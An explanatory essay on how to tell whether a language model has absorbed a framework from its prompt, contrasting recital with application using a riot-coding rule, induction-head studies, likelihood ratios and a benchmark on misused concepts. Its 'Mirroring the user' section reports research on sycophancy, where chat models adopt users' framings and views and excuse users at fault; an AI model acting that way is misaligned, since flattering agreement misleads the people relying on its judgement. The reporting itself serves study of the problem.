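# Recall and extension as evidence that a language model has absorbed a framework given in its prompt

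## What does it mean for a model to take in a framework from its prompt?

Recall and extension are two kinds of evidence that a language model has absorbed a conceptual framework given in its prompt. In recall, the model reproduces the framework's terms, definitions or examples, word for word or in paraphrase. In extension, the model correctly applies the framework's procedure to cases that the framework's text neither includes nor answers. A pupil who can recite the definition of a mammal but classifies whales as fish shows recall without extension. For language models, "absorbed" can also describe several different states, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

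### Prompts, windows and weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. At each step, it computes which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The result depends on the model's weights and on the text it is currently processing. The weights are billions of numbers that the developer adjusted during training, first on a huge body of general text and then on smaller, more selective data. The prompt is the part of the current text that a user or an application supplies. The context window is the maximum amount of text, including both prompt and reply, that the model can use at once.

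*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of a million tokens for that model, which came out on September 1, 2026. A user can now paste in a whole manual and fill only a small part of the window.

Processing a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. When someone pastes a framework into a chat and asks a question about it, the application sends the whole conversation through the same fixed weights, and does so again at every later turn, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains. A new conversation starts without the framework. Products that seem to remember things from one conversation to the next keep written notes and insert them into the new context window. Similarly, an AI agent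 with frozen weights that resolves a difficult request today starts from zero when the request comes back tomorrow, so Tablan and Taylor (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, give the agent an external store of written rules. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that, unlike ordinary prompting, writes a prompt's effect into the weights, so that the model can behave as if the prompt were there when it isn't.

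So the comparison with a human student needs some care. A student usually sits the exam with the book closed. The model sits an open-book exam every time, with the definitions still in the window while it answers, and "taking in" the framework can't mean storing it for later. It has to mean something about how the text in the window affects what comes out. (There is a practical wrinkle. When a long conversation nears the limit, some applications replace it with a summary, which may drop details. From then on the model is working from a summary of the framework, possibly without the exception clause that somebody took trouble to write.)

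Researchers usually call it in-context learning when a model adapts to its prompt. Brown and colleagues defined the term and distinguished three settings by the number of worked examples in the prompt: zero-shot prompts contain only an instruction, one-shot prompts contain one example, and few-shot prompts typically contain ten to a hundred. Much of the later research concentrated on few-shot prompts, in which the model has to infer how the inputs relate to the outputs. A framework, by contrast, consists mostly of definitions and instructions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that the term should also cover adapting to these, as well as to explanations and role descriptions.

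Lampinen and colleagues argue that a model can learn from its prompt even though its weights don't change. If it is given a truly novel definition and uses it to answer later questions correctly, they say, it has learned something. That seems right, but the argument depends heavily on the definition being truly novel. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task afresh from its prompt or recognises one from training, and a framework built around familiar words contains much that a model could recognise. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a separate term, context learning, for acquiring and applying knowledge that training did not supply, such as the legal system of an invented country. They contrast it with picking up the format of a task from a few examples.

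### The framework and its operation

A framework, as the term is used here, is a set of terms, their definitions, and at least one operation, which is a step that a user of the framework carries out on a case. The operation distinguishes a framework from a glossary. In a diagnostic manual the operation produces a classification, in an economic model a prediction, and in an ethical theory a verdict.

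The operation is the part worth testing because a framework makes a difference only through it. Two people can share every term in a framework and still disagree about every case if they carry out the operation differently. A model can also copy the terms and definitions from the prompt, but the prompt doesn't contain the result of the operation on a new case.

The codebooks used in political science are a good example of such a framework. A codebook defines categories and gives rules for sorting texts into them, so that researchers can turn news reports into data. Bueno de Mesquita, Fair and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring political violence in Pakistan*, used one to build a dataset called BFRS, which sorts 28,731 incidents reported by the newspaper Dawn between January 1988 and November 2011 into twelve types. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, rearranged that codebook for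 use in a prompt. It is 1,614 words long, or 2,083 tokens with the Llama 3 tokenizer, which is roughly the size of GPT-3's entire context window in 2020 and about 0.2% of a million-token window.

In Halterman and Keith's version, a category has a label, a short definition, clarifications about what falls inside and outside it, and examples of both. The task is to read a news report and return the one label that fits best. The category "riot" covers a violent clash between two or more sizeable groups, and also an informally assembled crowd that becomes violent. Neither group can be a state force, so an example in which a mob beat up police officers who were raiding a gambling den is labeled "violent political demonstration", even though the incident had little to do with politics. But if two or more clashes take place around a single event and the police are involved, the label is "riot".

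A reader wouldn't guess this rule from the word "riot". In everyday English, a mob fighting the police is a clear case of a riot. ACLED, which tracks political violence in every country, also counts crowds that clash with government forces under "riots" in its codebook. CAMEO, another widely used scheme, merges riots and violent political demonstrations into one category, as Halterman and Keith point out. A researcher who compared riot counts across these schemes without noticing this would mistake differences in definition for differences in events.

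The word "riot" therefore comes with a default answer, which is the answer the model would give about a case without the framework in its prompt. For a mob fighting the police, the default answer is presumably "riot", whereas the BFRS answer is different unless there are repeated clashes.

Now suppose that a user pastes in the codebook and asks what counts as a riot. Here is an invented answer that recites the rule:

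> Under this codebook, a riot is a violent clash between sizeable groups, or violence by a single crowd that gathered informally. Neither side may be a state force, unless two or more clashes involving the police occur around one event.

There is nothing wrong with it. But the user could have got the same thing by scrolling up.

For a new case, take a report that Halterman and Keith use as an illustration. Shia schoolboys demonstrated for the release of a student whom the Rangers, a Pakistani paramilitary force, had detained over an earlier disturbance. After negotiating with the police the boys were about to disperse, but they ran into Rangers at a barricade, and scuffles and firing followed. An answer that applies the rule might go like this (also invented):

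> This is a violent political demonstration, not a riot, because the boys had gathered over a detention and fought the Rangers, a state force. The report mentions an earlier disturbance but describes only one clash, so the exception for repeated clashes does not apply.

This answer contains things that are nowhere in the codebook. Somebody, or something, had to work out that the Rangers count as a state force and that the earlier disturbance might matter. (A careful human coder might well want to know more about that disturbance before ruling the exception out.)

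Halterman and Keith also print a real answer to this report from Mistral-7B, a small open model. It gives the same label with a worse explanation. Mistral-7B's stated reason for ruling out a riot is that the crowd was not clashing with another group. But the crowd was clashing with the Rangers, and the relevant point is that the Rangers belong to the state. The explanation also omits the earlier disturbance. The model may have applied the exclusion and explained it badly, or the exclusion may have played no part in its answer. One answer isn't enough to tell which, and Halterman and Keith built a set of tests on this codebook partly to find out whether a model follows the definitions or the labels.

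### Six things that "absorbed" can mean

Someone who claims that a model has absorbed the riot rule could have any of the following in mind.

1. The model encodes the rule internally. As it processes the prompt, the network computes long lists of numbers for each token, and those numbers may carry the distinction between state forces and everyone else. The evidence has to come from inside the network, for instance from a simple classifier that can read the distinction off the numbers. Even then the information may be idle. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "deployable" in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and "inert" if it does not, even when a researcher can decode it. So finding the distinction is one job, and showing that it does anything is another,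 which calls for something like altering the numbers and watching whether the answer changes.

2. The model can repeat the rule. This is the cheapest sense to check. Ask for the definition and compare it with the text.

3. The model can paraphrase the rule, for example as "fights with the police don't count, unless they keep happening over the same thing". String comparison no longer works, so a grader has to decide whether the meaning survived. The exception is the part to watch, because a paraphrase can lose it and still sound complete.

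4. The model applies the rule on request. The evidence is a correct label on a new report, which means that somebody has to find or write the report and establish the right label first. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, show how to keep this apart from repeating and paraphrasing, although they study facts that they train into a model's weights. One of their invented facts is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A recall question asks about its phase behaviour, and a paraphrase question asks what happens to it below −10 °C. An application question asks how to make solid Zorvathine liquid (cool it). A harder question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They grade each answer twice. An answer to the vessel question that states the melting behaviour and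 never gets to the vessel passes the lenient grading and fails the strict one. The counterpart for the riot rule is an answer that quotes the state-force exclusion beautifully and never commits to a label.

5. The model applies the rule unasked. Say that the user pasted in the codebook an hour ago and now wants a table of the riots in twenty new reports, without mentioning the codebook again. Does the table leave out the mobs that fought the police? A test of this needs a task that falls under the framework and gives no reminder of it. Failure is also harder to interpret here than when the user asks for the rule by name, since the user may have moved on and may want "riot" in its ordinary sense.

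6. The model accepts the rule as true or right. "True" hardly fits a codebook, whose definitions are conventions, so acceptance would have to mean something like treating the BFRS line between riots and demonstrations as the right place to draw one. For an ethical theory or a theory of history there would be more to accept. Either way, correct labels are the wrong place to look, at least on their own: a research assistant can code by the BFRS rule all week and think it silly, and a model can apply the BFRS rule to one report and ACLED's to the next. Better evidence would include how the model assesses the rule when someone asks for an assessment, and whether that assessment holds up when the user's own opinion of the rule changes.

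The definitions do not guarantee that a model that meets one of them also meets all those listed before it.

Most people who paste a framework into a prompt mainly want the model to apply it, on request and preferably unasked as well. But they also want the framework itself to determine how the model handles the cases it covers, and this is the sense of absorption worth testing for. Suppose a report describes two rival student groups fighting in the street with no police nearby. The correct BFRS label is "riot", which is also the model's default answer. A model that returns "riot" has applied the right label on request, but it might have done the same without the codebook in its prompt.

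## Why does applying a framework count for more than repeating it?

A result is evidence that a model has absorbed a framework only if the result would be less likely without absorption. Repeating the framework is weak evidence, because a language model can reproduce almost any text in its context window, whether or not that text affects the rest of its output. A correct answer on a new case is stronger evidence, provided that the model would get the case wrong without absorbing the framework.

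### How a model copies from its prompt

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For every token, a head assigns a weight to each of the tokens before it and draws mostly on those with large weights. Copying was one of the first functions researchers identified in some of these heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes heads that complete a sequence of the form A, B, …, A with another B.

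Suppose the riot rule in the BFRS codebook contains the words "state force". When the model is writing out the rule and has just produced "state", producing "force" next requires two attention heads in different layers.

1. While the model processes the codebook, a head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. The word "force" now carries the information that "state" came just before.
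2. At the newly written "state", the induction head, in a later layer, gives most weight to the position whose record matches. That position holds "force".
3. The induction head's output raises the probability of the token at that position, so "force" becomes the likely next word.

The same steps then repeat from "force" to the end of the sentence. Some heads match several recent tokens instead of one, which helps when "state" occurs more than once.

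Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a random string of tokens twice. Because the string is random, the model can reliably predict the second half only by copying the first. This copying works for any tokens, so a model can recite a sound definition, a self-contradictory one or a page of gibberish in the same way.

The mechanism involves more parts in larger models, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the core principle as the same. The mechanism also has a good deal of redundancy. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports an experiment in which the five identifiable induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's gain from copying. Disabling the whole group of heads around them removed nearly all of it, although the surrounding heads did almost nothing individually. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026)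 describes models with a dedicated copying component. They copied better than ordinary models of the same size, while the rest of the network developed 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15. If copying can be moved into a separate component, it presumably depends little on whatever else the model does with a text.

### Why paraphrase is only slightly better

Asking for the rule in different words would probably do little to get around this, because models can copy meaning as well as wording. In four open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of copying heads, which they describe in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. The token induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described copy one token at a time, while these concept induction heads carry the meaning of a whole word, which the model can then express in other ways.

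To separate the roles of token induction heads and concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues disabled the strongest heads of each kind and had the models continue lists of words. Without its token induction heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and supply synonyms. Without its concept induction heads, it got worse at translation and synonyms but copied nonsense as well as before. They also took the output of the concept heads from a prompt translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted it into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child".

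In the most relevant experiment, Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token induction heads in Llama-2-7b and prompted it to copy a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, in which the narrator has reread some comments on a poem "not without pleasure". The model produced a fluent paraphrase that left out the pleasure. Llama-3-8b, prompted to copy a short loop of Python code, rewrote it in a more compact form. Neither model was asked to interpret anything. They paraphrased because they could no longer copy word for word.

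(The lost phrase is a small qualification in the middle of a sentence, much like the riot rule's exception for repeated clashes.)

Paraphrase is still slightly better evidence than quotation because it has to preserve meaning, and gibberish can't be paraphrased. A tester can also ask for more than a simple paraphrase, such as an explanation with a new example of a riot. But the model has to apply the framework to get a new example right, so that request tests extension.

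### Models that copy but do not apply

Repeating a framework would be better evidence that a model had absorbed it if the same mechanism both copied and applied rules. This looked possible in 2022, when Olsson and colleagues suggested that copying circuits called induction heads, or looser versions of them, might account for most in-context learning. They called their evidence for large models correlational.

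Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task a set of examples illustrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. In 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, they disabled one type of head while sparing the strongest heads of the other type, then measured accuracy after ten worked examples. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as much harm as disabling heads at random. The earlier result depended on a different measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Much of that improvement comes from text that repeats itself.

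The two types of head are connected, because many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training. A model may have to learn to copy from its prompt before it can learn to do anything more complex with it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a billion-parameter model without counting its predictions of any token that an induction head could have supplied. That removed 31.7% of the training signal. The model's accuracy at repeating random strings was 66% below that of an otherwise identical model trained normally. Yet on 34 tasks that call for an answer outside the prompt (Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt: ?), it scored 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normally trained model. When the researchers also kept the target answer out of the worked examples, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the normally trained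 model.

These scores are low and come from small models, and the models learned "Cairo" in training, so the tasks provide little evidence about frameworks themselves. But they suggest that the ability to copy and the ability to follow a task can develop separately.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a framework, though a tiny one. Each prompt defines four word endings, for instance *-il* for small, *-or* for big, *-um* for one and *-nak* for many. It then shows three of the four combinations on made-up words, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and asks for the word for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

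Of 17 open models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied while the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 applied the definitions.

Yang and colleagues also followed models through training. OLMo-2-7B, the model they sampled most densely, could recover each ending from its definition and reproduce the combinations in the prompt hundreds of billions of training tokens before it could rank the missing combination first. Its accuracy rose above chance at around 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write the missing form unaided only at about 3.6 trillion. For a large part of its training, then, it could recall the definitions in its prompt but couldn't combine two of them. Current frontier models would presumably find this task easy, but the same gap may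 appear with a harder framework.

### Mirroring the user

Chat models also adopt a user's language without being asked to. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in real conversations with ChatGPT. For each of a hundred common nouns, Blevins calculated how much more likely a reply was to contain the noun when the previous message did. In English, the average increase was 44 percentage points for ChatGPT's replies to users and 14 points for users' replies to ChatGPT.

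Some of this is just what answering a question involves, since someone who asks about batteries will get an answer about batteries. But people who answered technical questions on a support channel for the Ubuntu operating system scored only 10 points. (Their exchanges were about a tenth as long, which left a noun less room to come back, so the comparison isn't quite fair to ChatGPT.)

The ChatGPT conversations date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) compared 16 open models with people by having each model fill in turns of existing dialogues. Models often matched the preceding turn more closely than the original speakers had, though larger models and those trained to follow instructions did so less. Instruction-trained models still repeated proper nouns more than people did. A framework's coined terms are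 similar to proper nouns because synonyms can't replace them, so an ordinary chat model that has just read the terms should be expected to use them fluently.

Models also tend to go along with a user's assumptions. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models about 3,000 requests for personal advice. One came from a longboarder who wanted to become more fearless after some bad falls and a near miss with a car. A person replied that fear is a valuable friend, while GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming more fearless. Overall, the models accepted the framing of the question in 90% of their answers, compared with 60% for people. A framework in a prompt is this kind of framing, because asking which BFRS category fits a report assumes that one of them does.

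Sycophancy usually means excessive agreement with users, but the term covers several behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and separated open agreement from subtler forms, such as adopting a user's slant without endorsing it. Open agreement with a user's factual errors appeared in 44 of the papers. Quiet adoption of a user's opinions or interpretations appeared in 16, and is closer to what happens with a framework.

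*Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) examined this quieter form in people's own long conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges put their everyday questions to GPT-4.1 Mini, each in a single continuous conversation. They averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens each. The researchers then had either GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude Sonnet 4 explain a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, once with the student's conversation in the context window and once without it. The students rated how close each explanation came to their own views, from 1 to 4. The researchers first called this reflection of a user's viewpoint "perspective mimesis", then renamed it "perspective sycophancy" in the final version of the paper.

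Having the conversation in the window made no significant difference on its own, but the models' explanations sounded more like the student when the conversation revealed more about the student's views. The models also guessed each student's politics, and the students scored the guesses from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point went with a rise in the similarity rating of 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A very accurate guess therefore went with a rating 0.24 to 0.40 points higher than when the model declined to guess. The effect is modest and the group was small. The researchers also couldn't control which students' views the models would understand, so something else about the more revealing conversations might be responsible.

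The results for plain agreement were different. Jain and colleagues also gave five models ten scenarios based on Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Adding information from a student's conversation made four of the models more likely to find no fault with the poster. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short profile of the student raised the rate of such answers by 45 percentage points. But three models also became more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points, when the added text was unrelated synthetic conversations. So some of the agreement in a long chat may have nothing to do with what the user has written.

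A user who spends two weeks working out a theory in one long chat gives the model plenty of text from which to infer their outlook. If the model then starts to sound like the user, it may be mirroring them, so the resemblance is not good evidence that it has absorbed the theory. Newer models still have this problem. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in their consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. The apps were generally more sycophantic, with some large exceptions, such as DeepSeek's when it judged who was to blame in a conflict. App users may therefore get more mirroring than published tests would suggest.

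### Retention and transfer

Teachers also have to find out whether pupils can use what they have learned or only repeat it. In *Rote Versus Meaningful Learning* (2002), the educational psychologist Richard Mayer distinguishes retention tests, in which learners recall material in much the form in which they met it, from transfer tests, in which they use it to solve new problems. Mayer imagines three students who read a textbook chapter on electrical circuits. Amy remembers little and can't solve any problems. Becky remembers nearly all the terms and facts but can't use them to solve problems. Carla can do both. Becky and Carla would both do well on a retention test, so it takes a transfer test to tell them apart.

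In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman describes a whole class of students like Becky, whom he taught in Rio de Janeiro in the early 1950s. The students had strips of polaroid, a material that lets through only light polarised in one direction, and Feynman asked how to find out which direction that was. They had no idea, even after he suggested looking at the light reflected from the bay outside. Then he asked about Brewster's angle. They at once defined it as the angle at which light reflected from a medium with an index of refraction is completely polarised, and they also knew the direction of the polarisation. But they had never connected "a medium with an index of refraction" with water, and they discovered that the light from the bay was polarised only when Feynman told them to look at it through the polaroid and turn the strip.

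The connection they missed is the same kind of step as recognising that the Rangers are a state force. This step isn't in any definition, but the definition can't be applied to the case without it.

Recital gives a tester even less evidence about a model than it gave Feynman about those students. Becky has at least memorized the chapter, and a retention test can show that. A model can read the framework in its prompt during the test, so a correct recital mostly shows that the text was there.

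Psychologists call transfer near when the new problem closely resembles the original material, and far when it doesn't. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002), argued that researchers had been using these words for quite different things. They proposed describing the distance along six dimensions: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting, and the form of the task, such as written or spoken. Separately, they asked how much the learner has to do unprompted, since carrying out a procedure on instruction demands less than recognising that it applies.

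Only some of this applies to a model with the text in its window. The field of knowledge, the purpose and the form still matter, but the room and the time elapsed as such do not. For the riot rule, a near case would be another newspaper report from Pakistan about a crowd and the police. A farther one would be a diary entry from Victorian London about a crowd that fought a company of soldiers. Whether a model applies a rule unasked or only on request is also a close counterpart to how much a learner does unprompted.

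Success on near cases doesn't guarantee success on far ones. Yang and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on documents containing definitions of word endings followed by questions about them. All five reached or approached a perfect score on the word-ending task, but by the criterion the researchers had set in advance, none improved on other tests that also require combining rules from the prompt. A result on near cases is mainly evidence about near cases, and showing that a model can use a framework more generally requires testing it on far cases too.

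### The likelihood ratio

How much more is application worth than recital? The standard way to measure the strength of a piece of evidence is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the model has absorbed the framework) ÷ P(result if it has not)

Multiplying the initial odds of absorption by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against absorption. The probabilities below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for models in general, and they will differ between frameworks.

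Reciting a framework correctly is weak evidence that a model has absorbed it, because copying is easy either way. If a model that has absorbed the framework recites it correctly 98% of the time, and one that hasn't does so 94% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.94, or about 1.04. A correct recital would then move a tester from 50% confidence to 51%. If the probabilities for a correct paraphrase are 95% and 85%, the ratio is still only about 1.1. A failed recital is rare, but it is stronger evidence against absorption than a correct one is for it, because its ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.06, or a third.

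Now take ten discriminating cases, on which the framework's answer differs from the default answer. Suppose that a model which has absorbed the framework gets each one right with a probability of 85%, and that one which hasn't gets each one right with a probability of 20%, through luck or for some unrelated reason. Suppose also that the cases are independent, so that for each kind of model, success on one case makes success on the next no more or less likely. Every right answer then multiplies the ratio by 0.85 ÷ 0.20, which is 4.25. Every wrong answer multiplies it by 0.15 ÷ 0.80, which is 0.1875. With *k* right answers out of ten:

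likelihood ratio = 4.25^*k* × 0.1875^(10 − *k*)

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of absorption, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recital | 1.04 | 51% |
| Nine of ten right | about 85,000 | over 99.99% |
| Seven of ten right | about 165 | 99.4% |
| Six of ten right | about 7 | 88% |
| Five of ten right | about 0.3 | 24% |
| Any score, if the default answer is also correct | 1 | 50% |
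| Ten right, if one shortcut solves them all | about 4 | 81% |

A single right answer on a discriminating case is as much evidence that a model has absorbed a framework as about 35 correct recitals, assuming the recitals are independent. That assumption overstates their value, because a model that can copy a definition once can copy it every time.

Five right answers are slight evidence against absorption, even though a model that hasn't absorbed the framework would get only two right on average. The score is unlikely either way, with a probability of less than 1% under absorption and less than 3% without it, so a tester who saw it would have reason to doubt the setup. The model may be applying the framework to one type of case and falling back on its default answer for another, which the tester can check by looking at which five it got right.

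The 85,000 depends on two assumptions, and either can fail without any change in the model's score.

One condition is that the cases distinguish a model that has absorbed the codebook from one that has not. The fight between rival student groups does not, because "riot" is both the codebook's answer and the default one. A model might get such a report right 85% of the time with or without the codebook, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.85 ÷ 0.85 = 1. Multiplying the ratios for any number of such reports still gives 1.

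The other is independence. Suppose the word "protest" appears in all ten test reports where the right label is "violent political demonstration". A model could label them all correctly by matching "protest" with "demonstration", ignoring who fought whom. If the model will get either all ten right or all ten wrong, they count as only one case, and ten right answers give a ratio of 0.85 ÷ 0.20, or about 4. Adding more reports of the same sort doesn't help much. If there is a 20% chance that a model without the framework uses the shortcut, and the shortcut works as well as the framework, the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5, so even a hundred right answers would leave the tester only 83% sure.

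Extension isn't automatically better evidence than recital, because a badly chosen set of new cases can show as little as asking for the definition, even though it looks far more demanding.

### Two senses of "costly"

People sometimes explain the difference by calling application a costly signal and repetition a cheap one. This is right in one sense of "costly", which is easy to confuse with another.

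The idea of a costly signal comes largely from the economist Michael Spence, whose *Job Market Signaling* (1973) asks how employers could learn anything from a degree that doesn't make anyone better at the job. In Spence's simplest example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and employers can't tell which are which. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. If the threshold is 1.5, only the more productive workers gain by reaching it, because it costs them 0.75 and the others 1.5. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the groups.

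Employers can learn something from a degree because education costs one group more than the other. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would reach the threshold or neither would, and employers would learn nothing from a degree, however expensive it was.

Applied to frameworks, "costly" in this sense means hard to produce without the property the tester is looking for, which is what the likelihood ratio measures. The analogy is limited because Spence's workers choose whether to study, while nothing here requires a model to weigh up advantages and disadvantages. Effort and length don't make an output "costly" either. "Violent political demonstration" is three words long and reciting the riot rule takes a paragraph, but the shorter output can easily be harder to get right without using the rule.

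Testing whether a model can apply a framework takes more work than testing whether it can repeat it. A few lines of code can check repetition by comparing two strings, but a test of application needs new material, a correct answer for each item, and a way to grade what the model writes. Researchers had already labelled thousands of incidents for the BFRS codebook. A user who has just invented a framework has no labelled examples and may be the only person who can say what the right answers are. The tester also has to run the model without the framework to find out what its default answers would be.

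An answer key made of human judgements quickly becomes expensive. Jain and colleagues screened more than 500 people to get 38 usable participants, and gave each of the 38 a $75 gift card for about five hours of work. Jain told MIT News that using people in evaluations is expensive but can reveal new insights. An automatic grader is cheaper but makes mistakes. In the same study, GPT-4o labelled whether an answer had found any fault with the user, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

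The cost of a test doesn't determine how strong its evidence is. Somebody could commission a hundred new reports about student brawls where no police were present, pay experts to label them, and learn nothing about whether a model uses the riot rule. Yang and colleagues' word-ending prompts are strong tests that cost almost nothing, because a program can generate both the definitions and the correct answers. That works for a toy framework about wugs, but for a framework that somebody wants to use, working out what follows from the definitions usually takes human judgement.

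Putting less effort into that judgement weakens the evidence. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the answer key or the grader is wrong on a fifth of the cases, at random. A model that has absorbed the framework then appears to get 71% right instead of 85%, and one that hasn't appears to get 32% right instead of 20%. Nine apparent successes out of ten then give a likelihood ratio of about 560, compared with 85,000 if the grading were accurate.

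## How often do models define a concept correctly and then misuse it?

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models from 2024 and early 2025 often misused concepts they had defined correctly. After a correct definition, they misclassified about 27% of examples and failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or alter one.

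In the researchers' opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", and chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no. They call such a failure a potemkin, after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

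### Why a short exam works for people

An exam can test only a few of the cases a concept applies to. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that teachers trust the result anyway because people misunderstand a concept in a small number of regular ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two poems are enough to expose the mistake.

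The formal version starts with the set *X* of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels every text in *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, which contains *f\** and the human misunderstandings. A keystone set *S* is then a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

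if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**

So a person who misunderstands the concept can't get everything in *S* right.

Suppose people make only two mistakes about haiku. Some expect a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, and others accept any three-line poem. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone set, because people with either misunderstanding will accept it and only people who understand haiku will reject it. A model that rejects 5-8-5 poems but also rejects valid haiku that mention machinery would pass this test, because no person makes the machinery mistake and so no examiner thought to check for it.

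A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation of a concept agrees with the correct one, *f\**, on a keystone set but differs from it elsewhere. Keystones are a valid test for models if every way a model can misunderstand the concept is also in *F*ₕ, the set of human interpretations. A person who has misunderstood the concept has no chance of passing a keystone set, so passing is perfect evidence that a person understands it. We don't know how likely a model that has misunderstood is to pass, so the likelihood ratio for models is also unknown.

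A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. But people usually want to know how the model will use the concept outside the exam.

### The benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as their test of understanding, on the assumption that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They picked 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each one, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

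The models then had to use the concepts. In the classification task, they judged whether an example was a true instance of a concept. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each writer showed a given bias.

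In the generation task, the models wrote instances of a concept under constraints, such as a text about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for example by filling a gap in a haiku or adding a line of dialogue to a Reddit post to make clear that the writer did not have a particular bias.

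The potemkin rate is the proportion of these questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing.

These numbers are not on the same scale. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classification to make a rate of 1 correspond to chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. They did not double the other two rates, so 0.40 there means 40% wrong. (One version of the paper gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the rates of the seven models average 0.55.) With the doubling undone, the results look like this:

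| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27% | 40% | 40% |

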